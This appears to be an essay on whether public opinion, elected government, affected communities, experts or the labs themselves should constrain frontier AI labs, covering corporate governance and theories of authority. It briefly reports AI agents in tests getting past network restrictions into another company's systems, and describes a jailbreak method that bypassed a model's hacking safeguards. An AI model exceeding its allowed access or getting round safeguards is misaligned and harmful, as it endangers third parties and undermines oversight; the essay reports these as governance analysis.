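# Whose Preferences Should Constrain a Frontier AI Lab When the Public and the Government Disagree

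## The question, the groups with a claim, and what legitimacy means

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed Dario Amodei's call for slower development, made in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Trump rejected it the next day because he wanted to keep the American lead over China, NPR reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults said in a poll later that month that AI was developing too quickly.

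The companies are frontier labs, which develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Amodei, who runs one of them, Anthropic, wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". But that month most of the public leaned one way and the president leaned the other. Whose preferences, if anyone's, should limit a lab's expansion (training a stronger model or building a data centre) or its deployment (making a model available to users)?

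### Who has a claim

Four groups outside the lab have a claim, and the lab's own judgement is a fifth candidate. Their powers are very unequal.

Even a majority of the public can affect a lab only through somebody else's decision, whether people vote, stop buying a product or answer a survey.

Elected officials have the most formal power, since a legislature can license, tax, fine or forbid. The United States has so far applied little of this power to frontier AI. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on the subject. California and New York have passed laws that require labs to disclose what their frontier models can do but give regulators no power to halt a deployment, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been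 able to restrict a model's access to the European market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, though it cannot stop a company in California from training the model.

Affected communities are the people a decision hits hardest, such as residents beside a planned data centre or workers whose jobs a model can do. Residents can fight a building permit, sometimes successfully, but even a town that can refuse the building gets no hearing on what the company trains inside it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the labs' voluntary commitments. One test was whether affected people keep a practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions. Rost found that ability under strain more consistently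 than the means of correcting or shutting down a system, but did all the rating alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

Expert bodies include the independent evaluators who test models and the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that these bodies can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Amodei has promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access close to an employee's. They will see more than earlier evaluators did but will not have a veto.

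The remaining group is the lab itself, which makes the decision. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to widely release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system. No regulator had required that choice, and according to Just Security, no government could have prevented a wide release. The lab also knows more than anyone outside it. "I don't see what you see in the lab," David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote in his reply to the lab heads, quoted by NPR. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a lab can slow only its own work, not that of its rivals.

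### Legitimacy, authority and acceptance

Philosophers use the word "legitimacy" to discuss whether somebody who holds this much power is entitled to it. The word has two senses that are easy to confuse, which Buchanan and Keohane separate in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has that right. People who argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually arguing about the right itself, so a survey of beliefs would not settle their argument.

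"Acceptance" is a plainer word for legitimacy in the sociological sense, which means that people go along with a decision or think it proper. "Legitimacy" can then mean the moral standing to make a decision that others must live with. Authority is stronger than legitimacy, since it is the standing to give others a duty to comply even when they think the decision is mistaken.

The Mythos decision is a case of acceptance without agreed legitimacy. Just Security's article welcomed Anthropic's restraint but expressed alarm that the decision had been Anthropic's to make. These two reactions are compatible. Authority can also exist without acceptance. A court's acquittal of a hated defendant binds the police even if few people think the verdict is right.

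Legitimacy and authority are harder to distinguish. The standard treatment is the philosopher Allen Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), which defines political power as the attempt to hold a monopoly on making, applying and enforcing laws within a jurisdiction. A body has political legitimacy if it is morally justified in wielding that power. It has political authority if the people under its rules also owe it obedience, so that anyone who disobeys wrongs the body itself. By these definitions, an occupying army could have legitimacy without authority if it were justified in keeping order in a collapsed state but the inhabitants owed it no obedience. They may still have good reasons to comply, for instance that the rules forbid murder or that the soldiers punish offenders.

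Buchanan thinks that virtually no government has authority, in the sense of a right to its citizens' obedience, but that this matters much less than philosophers have supposed, because a government can be justified in ruling without that right. To be justified, it must do a credible job of protecting basic human rights, respect those rights in doing so, and not have wrongly deposed a legitimate predecessor. He adds that where institutions allow people to authorise their government democratically, only a democratic government is legitimate, and citizens then owe compliance to one another.

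He also sets aside a third notion, authoritativeness, which good mechanics and astronomers have. People do better by following a mechanic's advice about their car, but this gives the mechanic no right to rule over anyone. Similarly, if an expert body is right about a model's dangers, the lab has a strong reason to listen, but a right to impose rules on the lab would need some further argument.

These terms fit a company only loosely. A lab makes no laws, and Buchanan treats even administrators' control inside a prison as power delegated by the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), recent writers tend to find the restriction to states too narrow, but the entry describes extending the concept to international institutions, not to firms. The distinction between justification and authority is still useful here. A lab that releases a model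 is not ordering strangers to do anything, so it needs no authority over them, but it does need a justification for a choice they will have to live with. A government that orders the lab to stop, and expects the lab to consider itself bound by the order, is claiming authority.

### How much a preference can weigh

Even a group with a good claim may not be entitled to decide the matter. Its preference can serve as a constraint, an input, or information. A constraint settles the matter. An input is one reason among others and can be outweighed. Information is useful to the lab, for example in predicting how customers will react to a launch, but doesn't in itself give the lab a reason to defer.

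A lab could treat the finding that most adults think AI is moving too fast as a constraint, an input, or information. If the lab treated it as a constraint, it would slow down. If it treated the finding as an input, it would weigh it against other interests, such as those of patients who might gain from faster medical research, and could reasonably decide to continue. If it treated the finding as information, it might only hire more public relations staff.

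The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority helps distinguish a constraint from other reasons. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a directive from a legitimate authority replaces some of a person's existing reasons rather than adding to them. When a teacher sets homework, for example, the pupil is not supposed to weigh the instruction against the appeal of a free afternoon. Raz's usual test for legitimate authority is whether people would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the directive than by judging for themselves. Public opinion on technical questions fits this test awkwardly, and experts seem more likely to meet it. Buchanan's democratic condition instead favours voters and the governments they authorise.

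Amodei's phrase "a say" could mean a constraint or an input, and much of the dispute is over which. Practice so far is closer to an input. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. They argue that in such exercises the company controls which questions people may answer and which recommendations count as feasible. That makes the public's view an input at most, and if the company can drop whatever conflicts with its commercial plans, the view seems to be no more than information.

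Rights also differ from preferences because they protect people whatever the majority wants. Cohen and Suzor argue that people need this protection because, although everybody has an interest in freedom from harassment, a majority may never pay attention to a particular threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group. If releasing a model would violate somebody's rights, public support for the release does not justify it.

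A preference also differs from a law. A law has passed through a procedure that gives it force, and it binds even the people who voted against it. It remains binding after opinion changes, until it is repealed. When Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to stay ahead of China, he was stating a preference, and a lab that slowed its own training the next morning would not have broken any law. An elected president's preference may deserve more weight than a private citizen's, but that has to be argued for, and calling the preference "the government's decision" assumes it without argument.

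### What a lab should do, what it may do, and who may force it

People in the September dispute often answered a different question from the one their opponents had raised. The dispute involved three questions: what a lab should do, all things considered; what it is legally or morally permitted to do; and who has the standing to compel a lab that has chosen badly.

Sacks told the lab heads to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. In the remarks NPR quoted, he addressed what labs may do and left them to judge whether their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. One can agree with him that Congress should not force a slowdown and still think every lab ought to choose one.

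Sacks's answer also doesn't address part of what Amodei had asked for. A lab needs no permission to slow down alone, but Amodei wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on common limits. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support, so the labs do need permission for those.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's claim that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but denies that Amodei, whose company he describes as winning the race, should set the pace. He also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

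### Why ask this of a company

Nobody demands a democratic mandate from a business such as a bakery, because the harms it imposes on its neighbours are small and ordinary law deals with most of them. A frontier lab can impose much larger risks, and on many more people who have never dealt with it.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that one party has power over another when it can change how the other's life goes, including by exposing them to risk. Such power is more troubling when its effects are more severe, when it reaches into more of a person's life and when it covers more people. A bakery has little power by any of these measures. By contrast, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No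 human directed the individual steps. The damage was small, but it fell on a third party, and OpenAI had decided to run the tests.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds a legitimacy problem in any private actor whose decisions could affect all of humanity, and a similar one in national projects, where one country decides for everyone. The second problem complicates the claims of both the American public and the American government, since neither an American majority nor an American president speaks for people in Kenya or Brazil.

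When a lab is open about its reasoning, people can read its rules but still have no part in making them. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "constitution", a document of principles for its models' behaviour. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits the constitution's writers with seriousness but objects that transparency is not democratic authorisation.

But lack of consent cannot be the whole complaint, because it applies to governments too. Buchanan argues that no state has, or is ever likely to have, the consent of everyone it rules, and that staying in a country is not consent when leaving would be too great a hardship. Citizens of a working democracy do have a say in who holds power and some means of contesting what those in power do. People exposed to a lab's risks have these only over a government that might regulate the lab, not over the lab itself, so it matters a lot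 whether the government acts.

A sensible reply is that companies already face constraints. Customers can leave, courts can award damages, and competitors can take business from a firm that blunders. Sacks, criticizing the labs' motives, told them that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. That liability already gives them a reason to be careful, without any new theory of legitimacy.

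The reply works well for ordinary harms. A company whose chatbot gives bad tax advice will lose users and may lose a lawsuit. The reply works less well for harm to outsiders, because customers look after their own interests and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by cancelling a subscription. Competition may even make things worse, since a firm that pauses can fall behind one that does not. Large financial commitments add to that pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Courts are the strongest part of the reply, but they mostly act after the damage, and the threat of a lawsuit deters least when the possible harm is more than the company could pay for. Amodei, for example, worries about a swarm of AI agents that could do hundreds of billions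 of dollars of damage across the internet within a year.

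## What frontier labs have promised, and who can enforce it

The threat of a lawsuit makes a lab careful only about harms for which a court would award damages. Labs have also made broader promises, in statements of principle, company charters and agreements with officials. Such a promise constrains a lab only if someone outside the company can enforce it or must approve changes to it. Otherwise the lab can drop the promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and may suffer only embarrassment.

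### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI has made the broadest promise. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, need to settle the key decisions about AI. He did not say which decisions are key or what counts as a democratic process. An act of Congress would presumably count, and a citizen panel might. The word "just" also leaves the labs some share in those decisions.

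Altman addressed this promise to the whole world, so nobody in particular has standing to enforce it. OpenAI can change it on its own, though he promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. That amounts to a promise of restraint, but OpenAI decides when such a period has begun.

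The company's 2018 Charter was more specific. In it, OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two texts and found nothing in the new one about stepping aside for a rival.

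Outsiders had no obvious way to enforce the Charter's promise either, and it would have been awkward to apply, since OpenAI would have had to decide which competitor was safe enough to help. But the promise had a trigger with no equivalent in Altman's 2026 text. A critic could point to a rival's progress and ask whether OpenAI ought to stop.

OpenAI addresses governments' use of its models separately, in *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which also covers law enforcement. OpenAI accepts that protecting people can involve hard tradeoffs, including force and intrusions on privacy, and says those decisions belong to governments, as long as they answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. But it will not support any partner's use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or the evasion of legal limits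 or oversight. So a democratic government's decisions constrain OpenAI in this field, but only within limits that OpenAI has set.

Those boundaries protect people whom a government might watch, arrest or attack, and these people are not parties to the contracts. OpenAI would enforce the boundaries through contract terms, technical safeguards and, ultimately, suspension of a partnership. The company expects its decisions to build up like case law, but it commits only to sharing them internally, so outsiders could not cite them as precedent.

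The Model Spec, which OpenAI revised in October 2026, publicly describes how the company's models should behave, for example when a user's instructions conflict with a developer's. It covers the models' conduct, so it helps little in deciding whether OpenAI should train or release a model.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI has made firmer commitments about who controls the company. It began as a nonprofit, and US state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. In October 2025, under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

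*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint every director of the company, and that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that bear on safety. It also reports that the attorneys general require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. OpenAI can rewrite its principles on its own, but to change these terms it would have to ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters in two states have indirect influence over whether the promise is kept.

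The Foundation is less independent than it sounds. Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would veto a release also oversee the business. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, says that Altman selected the current board, and doubts that its members are any more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023.

Those predecessors, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, had full legal control when they fired Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and little of the company would have remained without them. The board reversed itself, and the directors most concerned with safety left.

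### Anthropic's duty to balance

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it first sells shares to the public, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

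The duty does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. In 2023, Anthropic described the benefit of this corporate form as legal latitude for directors to consider harm to outsiders when they decide, for example, whether to deploy a system. The form does not make directors accountable to those outsiders, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

Delaware law narrows the group further by letting stockholders sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A clerk who loses a job to Claude could not bring such a case. A hedge fund could, but it would probably lose, since courts generally defer to informed directors with no personal stake in the decision.

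Anthropic has also promised to report to the public. It plans to publish a *Public Benefit Report* every year (Anthropic, 2026). In the first, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting". That report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created because it thought the corporate form didn't make its directors accountable enough.

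### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The Trust gets its power from Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023. Only the Trust holds this stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the original schedule as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money.

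The board has since grown. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it had seven seats in early October. Four were the Trust's to fill, and one of those was vacant. The securities filing confirms the main promise, that the Trust can elect a majority of the board.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and now choose their own successors after consulting the company. They hold no equity, and Anthropic pays them only for their time. In October 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, was the only one of the original five on the list. The others were the physicist Christopher Stubbs, the former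 Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

The Trust's first members included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust now looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Neither the public nor any government helps choose its members.

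Accounts of the Trust's powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The company must notify the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that the Trust can block a decision only if the directors it has elected vote as the trustees hope.

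According to the filing, Anthropic will also issue a single Class F share, before the share sale closes, to a company that its seven co-founders own. That share will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Anthropic warns members of the public who buy ordinary shares that their votes will generally not affect any outcome.

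The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms make a quick takeover of the board harder.

Stockholders can also change or end the Trust. Morley and his co-authors described three routes in 2023:

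- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. On those terms this route has now closed.
- A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", and the size of the required supermajority was to grow over time.

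Anthropic and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough can enforce the Trust's terms in court. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can complain if the trustees neglect them, but Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal instead. The goal is to benefit humanity, but this doesn't give the public a right to enforce the terms.

Before the filing, Fried described the failsafe as letting investors remove the trustees' directors. The new share classes seem to move much of that power to insiders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Amazon and Google, though investors, hold mostly non-voting stock.

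For three years, outsiders had to argue about all this without the Trust's governing text. A LessWrong post was still asking Anthropic to publish it on October 7. Anthropic did so less than three weeks later, judging by *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which lists the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits to the filing. Anthropic seems to have published the text because of securities law and its wish to sell shares, rather than because of public requests.

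### What Claude's constitution has to do with legitimacy

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude deals with legitimate power more directly than any of these corporate documents. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider how the person is gaining power (for instance, by winning a fair election or by fraud and coercion), whether courts, elections and a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. All three tests concern legitimacy in the moral sense, and a popular coup would fail them.

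Anthropic gives its own official decision-making processes the final say on the oversight of Claude. It argues that current laws and norms make it responsible for the model, and that a model that picked its own overseer would be dangerous; it does not claim to be wiser than everyone else. Those two arguments give Claude a reason to defer to Anthropic, but they don't settle whom Anthropic should defer to. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution and can revise that document, and nobody outside the company has a right to hold it to what the document says.

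### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Fried and Idan Reiter, in a paper that Gioino summarises, count only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. By that count, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of the Foundation or the Trust. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

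All three labs have published safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and describe how the labs would respond to them. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the frameworks cover which dangers call for which safeguards, and a lab could follow its framework fully without asking what anyone outside the lab wanted.

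### A release the public opposes and the government favours

Suppose a lab has trained a model that would speed up drug research and also do the work of many office staff. In polls, 60% of adults say the lab should not release it. The administration wants it on the market quickly to stay ahead of China. The release would be legal, and the lab has found no catastrophic danger in its own tests.

If the lab were OpenAI, both sides could quote Altman's principles. Opponents would argue that key decisions need a democratic process and that most people have rejected this decision. The administration would reply that the election it won was a democratic process and a poll is not. Altman also wrote that OpenAI should err on the side of caution under uncertainty, but he was discussing how to minimise harm, and people can oppose a product without thinking it dangerous.

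OpenAI's national security principles come closest to ranking whose preferences should constrain the lab. OpenAI puts its own list of forbidden uses first, then the decisions of accountable governments, and gives the public the role of electing officials. But this ranking applies to governments' own use of AI, so it would matter if the customer were the Pentagon but offers no guidance on a general release.

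The Foundation's committee could veto the release on safety grounds, but not because the release is unpopular, and probably not because it would eliminate office jobs. The attorneys general might take an interest, which would complicate the example because "the government" would then include state officials who disagreed with the president.

At Anthropic, the directors would have to balance the three interests in the charter. Office workers who stood to lose their jobs would clearly count as people the release materially affects, and so, perhaps, would patients waiting for drugs. But the directors must weigh those people's interests, not their opinions, so they would use the poll only as information about where the interests lay. The administration's wishes are not among the three interests, so they too would count only indirectly, for example because an angry government could hurt the business.

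The decision might never reach the board, since executives normally decide what to deploy. If it did, the Trust could not cast a vote. With one of the Trust's seats empty, as in October, the board would have had three directors elected by the Trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees could replace their directors afterwards, but by then people would be using the model. Claude would have no reason under the constitution to object, since a lawful but unpopular product launch is not an illegitimate seizure of power.

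Neither company has published a general order of priority among public opinion, elected government and affected people. Either could release the model or hold it back, and defend the choice by quoting its own documents.

### Vague and revocable promises

Critics conclude that such promises do little to constrain the labs. Terms like "democratic processes" and "balance" fit almost any decision, and OpenAI abandoned a more precise promise, the Charter's clause on helping a rival. During its restructuring, the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thinks this change matters little, because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety. If he is right, a mission's wording matters less than whether an outsider can enforce it.

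The labs answer that they cannot sensibly fix rules for a technology they do not yet understand. Altman recalls that OpenAI once hesitated to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and says that worry now looks misplaced. A permanent rule written then would have been a bad one. Anthropic has called its Trust an experiment from the start, and argued in 2023 that people rarely get such a design right on the first try. As a compromise, it chose the rising supermajority to make the Trust easy to correct early on and hard to undo once the stakes were high.

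The history of Ben & Jerry's partly supports them. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 the directors decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, though not necessarily for that reason alone. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights. Fried concludes that guardians work better when somebody can dismiss them, because the risk of dismissal keeps them from going too far. He therefore prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's, but admits that nobody has yet tested it under pressure.

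Three companies, one of them an ice cream company, are not much evidence, but the argument for keeping promises amendable is good. That doesn't mean the company that made the promise, or its founders and investors, should be the ones to amend it. OpenAI can also amend its agreement with the attorneys general, but only with the consent of officials who answer to voters. How much protection that gives depends on how firm the officials are. If OpenAI's structure gets in the way of selling shares, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked them to loosen the terms, and he notes that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

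## The case for following elected government

The case for following elected government starts from the fact that the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's agreement answer to voters, while most of the people who can rewrite a lab's other promises do not. Its supporters claim that the government has legitimate authority over a lab, not just power.

The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Joseph Raz have given influential accounts of when a claim like that is true. For Christiano, it depends mainly on whether everyone had an equal say in the decision. For Raz, it depends on how good a guide the government is.

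### Christiano's argument from equality

Christiano set out his argument in a 2008 book and restated it in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) and *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). It goes roughly like this:

1. People who live together need common rules on some matters, such as security and property.
2. They disagree about which rules are just, and further discussion doesn't end the disagreement.
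3. Everyone's judgement is fallible. It is also biased, since people know their own lives better than other people's and tend to see justice in whatever suits them.
4. If one group simply imposed its view, everybody else would have good reason to think that their interests had counted for less. People therefore need a way of settling common matters that they can see treats them as equals, even when they dislike the result. Christiano calls this public equality.
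5. A democratic procedure gives each person an equal say and so meets that need. Anyone who then refuses to go along with the result is claiming a right to decide that overrides everyone else's.

How much risk to accept from AI seems to be a matter for everyone, because nobody can opt out of the consequences. A lab's chief executive who thinks a new licensing law is foolish may be right, but the legislators who passed it also thought they were right, and the executive stands to gain or lose a lot of money. A company that disobeys the law puts its own judgement above everyone else's. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, imagines what a citizen could say to someone who disobeys such a law: "by disobeying it you fail to respect our equality".

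There are only a handful of frontier labs, so if one ignored a limit on training, the limit might achieve nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), philosophers have long worried that one citizen's disobedience makes no noticeable difference to whether a law achieves its purpose, but that worry hardly arises for a frontier lab.

In *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital* (2010), Christiano also argues that firms in a democracy must do more than obey the law. Within limits, they must cooperate with the aims of a democratic assembly, even at some cost to their profits. If Congress capped the size of training runs and a lab moved its largest runs to a country with no cap, the lab would have obeyed the statute but, on Christiano's view, still acted undemocratically.

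An obvious objection is that some people do judge better than others. The philosopher Jason Brennan, writing on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), says he justifiably trusts his brother-in-law, a surgeon, on medicine and his plumber on pipes, whatever biases any of them may have. By the same reasoning, perhaps the public should trust a lab on AI.

Christiano argues that people disagree both about what society should aim at and about how to identify the best judges of those aims, though he accepts that individuals can recognise superior knowledge. He would therefore have citizens choose the aims, including how to trade one against another, and have experts work out how to achieve them. A lab may well know best whether its model can write a dangerous computer virus, but its view has no special standing on how much of that danger to accept in return for faster drug research, because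 that is a choice between aims.

On this theory, the principle of equality that grounds democratic authority also limits it. If a legislature clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, its decision has no authority. Christiano gives the example of an assembly that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. He thinks it would be a mistake even to weigh the majority's decision against that citizen's vote. By the same reasoning, a lab would have no duty to obey a law that required it to help silence the opposition.

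### Raz's test

Raz asked in *The Problem of Authority* how anyone could justify subjecting their will to someone else's. His usual test, the normal justification thesis, was whether people would comply better with their existing reasons by following an authority than by judging for themselves. He also thought an authority should base its directives on those same reasons. A tax authority, for instance, helps people pay the fair share they ought to contribute anyway.

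Under this test, a government can have authority over one company but not another, or over a company's exports but not its research. Raz therefore doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

A frontier lab has reasons not to endanger outsiders and, by its own account, to benefit humanity. It could fail to act on them because of bias or weak resolve, both of which Raz mentioned, and a lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing is vulnerable to both. Raz also thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of governments' legitimacy, perhaps the main one. A lab that is willing to slow down if its rivals do too cannot arrange that alone, but a law could bind them all. Officials may also know things about foreign spies that no company knows.

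On technical questions, the test often favors the lab's own judgment, because the lab has studied its model for months and officials may have seen only a demonstration. It also weakens the case for deference when officials act for reasons unrelated to the lab's own. If they ordered a lab to hold back a model because the lab had annoyed the president, obeying would not help anyone act better on the reasons they already had.

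Raz made an exception for decisions that people ought to make for themselves even if they make them badly, such as choosing a present for a parent. The exception hardly helps a company, because exposing strangers to risk is not that kind of decision.

Critics object that Raz's test misses what is special about democracy. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that it fails to capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, denies that the soundness of democratic decisions can fully explain their authority. Under Christiano's theory, a lab would have a duty to obey a clumsy licensing law because Congress had passed it. Under Raz's, the lab would have to consider whether Congress was generally a better guide to AI risk than its own staff, and it might not be.

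### Statutes, orders and wishes

"The government wants this" can mean that the legislature has passed a statute, that an official has issued an order under powers the legislature delegated, or that an official has expressed a preference.

According to the democratic theory, a statute has authority in its own right because citizens have an equal say in the legislature through their representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the authority of the executive and the courts as only instrumental. They exist to carry out democratic decisions and to keep those decisions within the limits that equality sets. An official's order therefore gets its authority from the statute behind it, and only as far as that statute allows.

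A wish, such as Trump's remark to reporters about staying ahead of China, has no authority of its own. It might still carry some weight if it reflected an aim the legislature had already adopted, because on Christiano's account there is a duty to cooperate with such aims.

Raz's test can instead rank an agency's order above a statute. An agency with technical staff and fresh intelligence may judge a new model better than a legislature that last considered the subject five years ago, so its order could deserve more deference than the old statute. Under Raz's theory, a lab also has no duty to obey an official's wish, though the official may know something worth hearing.

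### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic received an order that was hard to classify under either theory. On June 9 it had released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

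Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to give access to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreign nationals inside the United States and among its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

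The order did not mention American users, but they also lost access. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but he did not say how those services would use them. Anthropic believed that what really prompted the directive was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it had turned up a few minor, known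 vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company, in a private notice called an "is-informed" letter, that the company needs a licence because its product might reach foreign military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never issued one this broad.

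The order also depended on a new interpretation of "export". Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill to extend the department's power to remote access was still before Congress.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether letting someone use the model counts as exporting it. Users send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on the answers to a huge number of questions, a practice known as distillation. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can work back from them to the source code. The essay calls the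 order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

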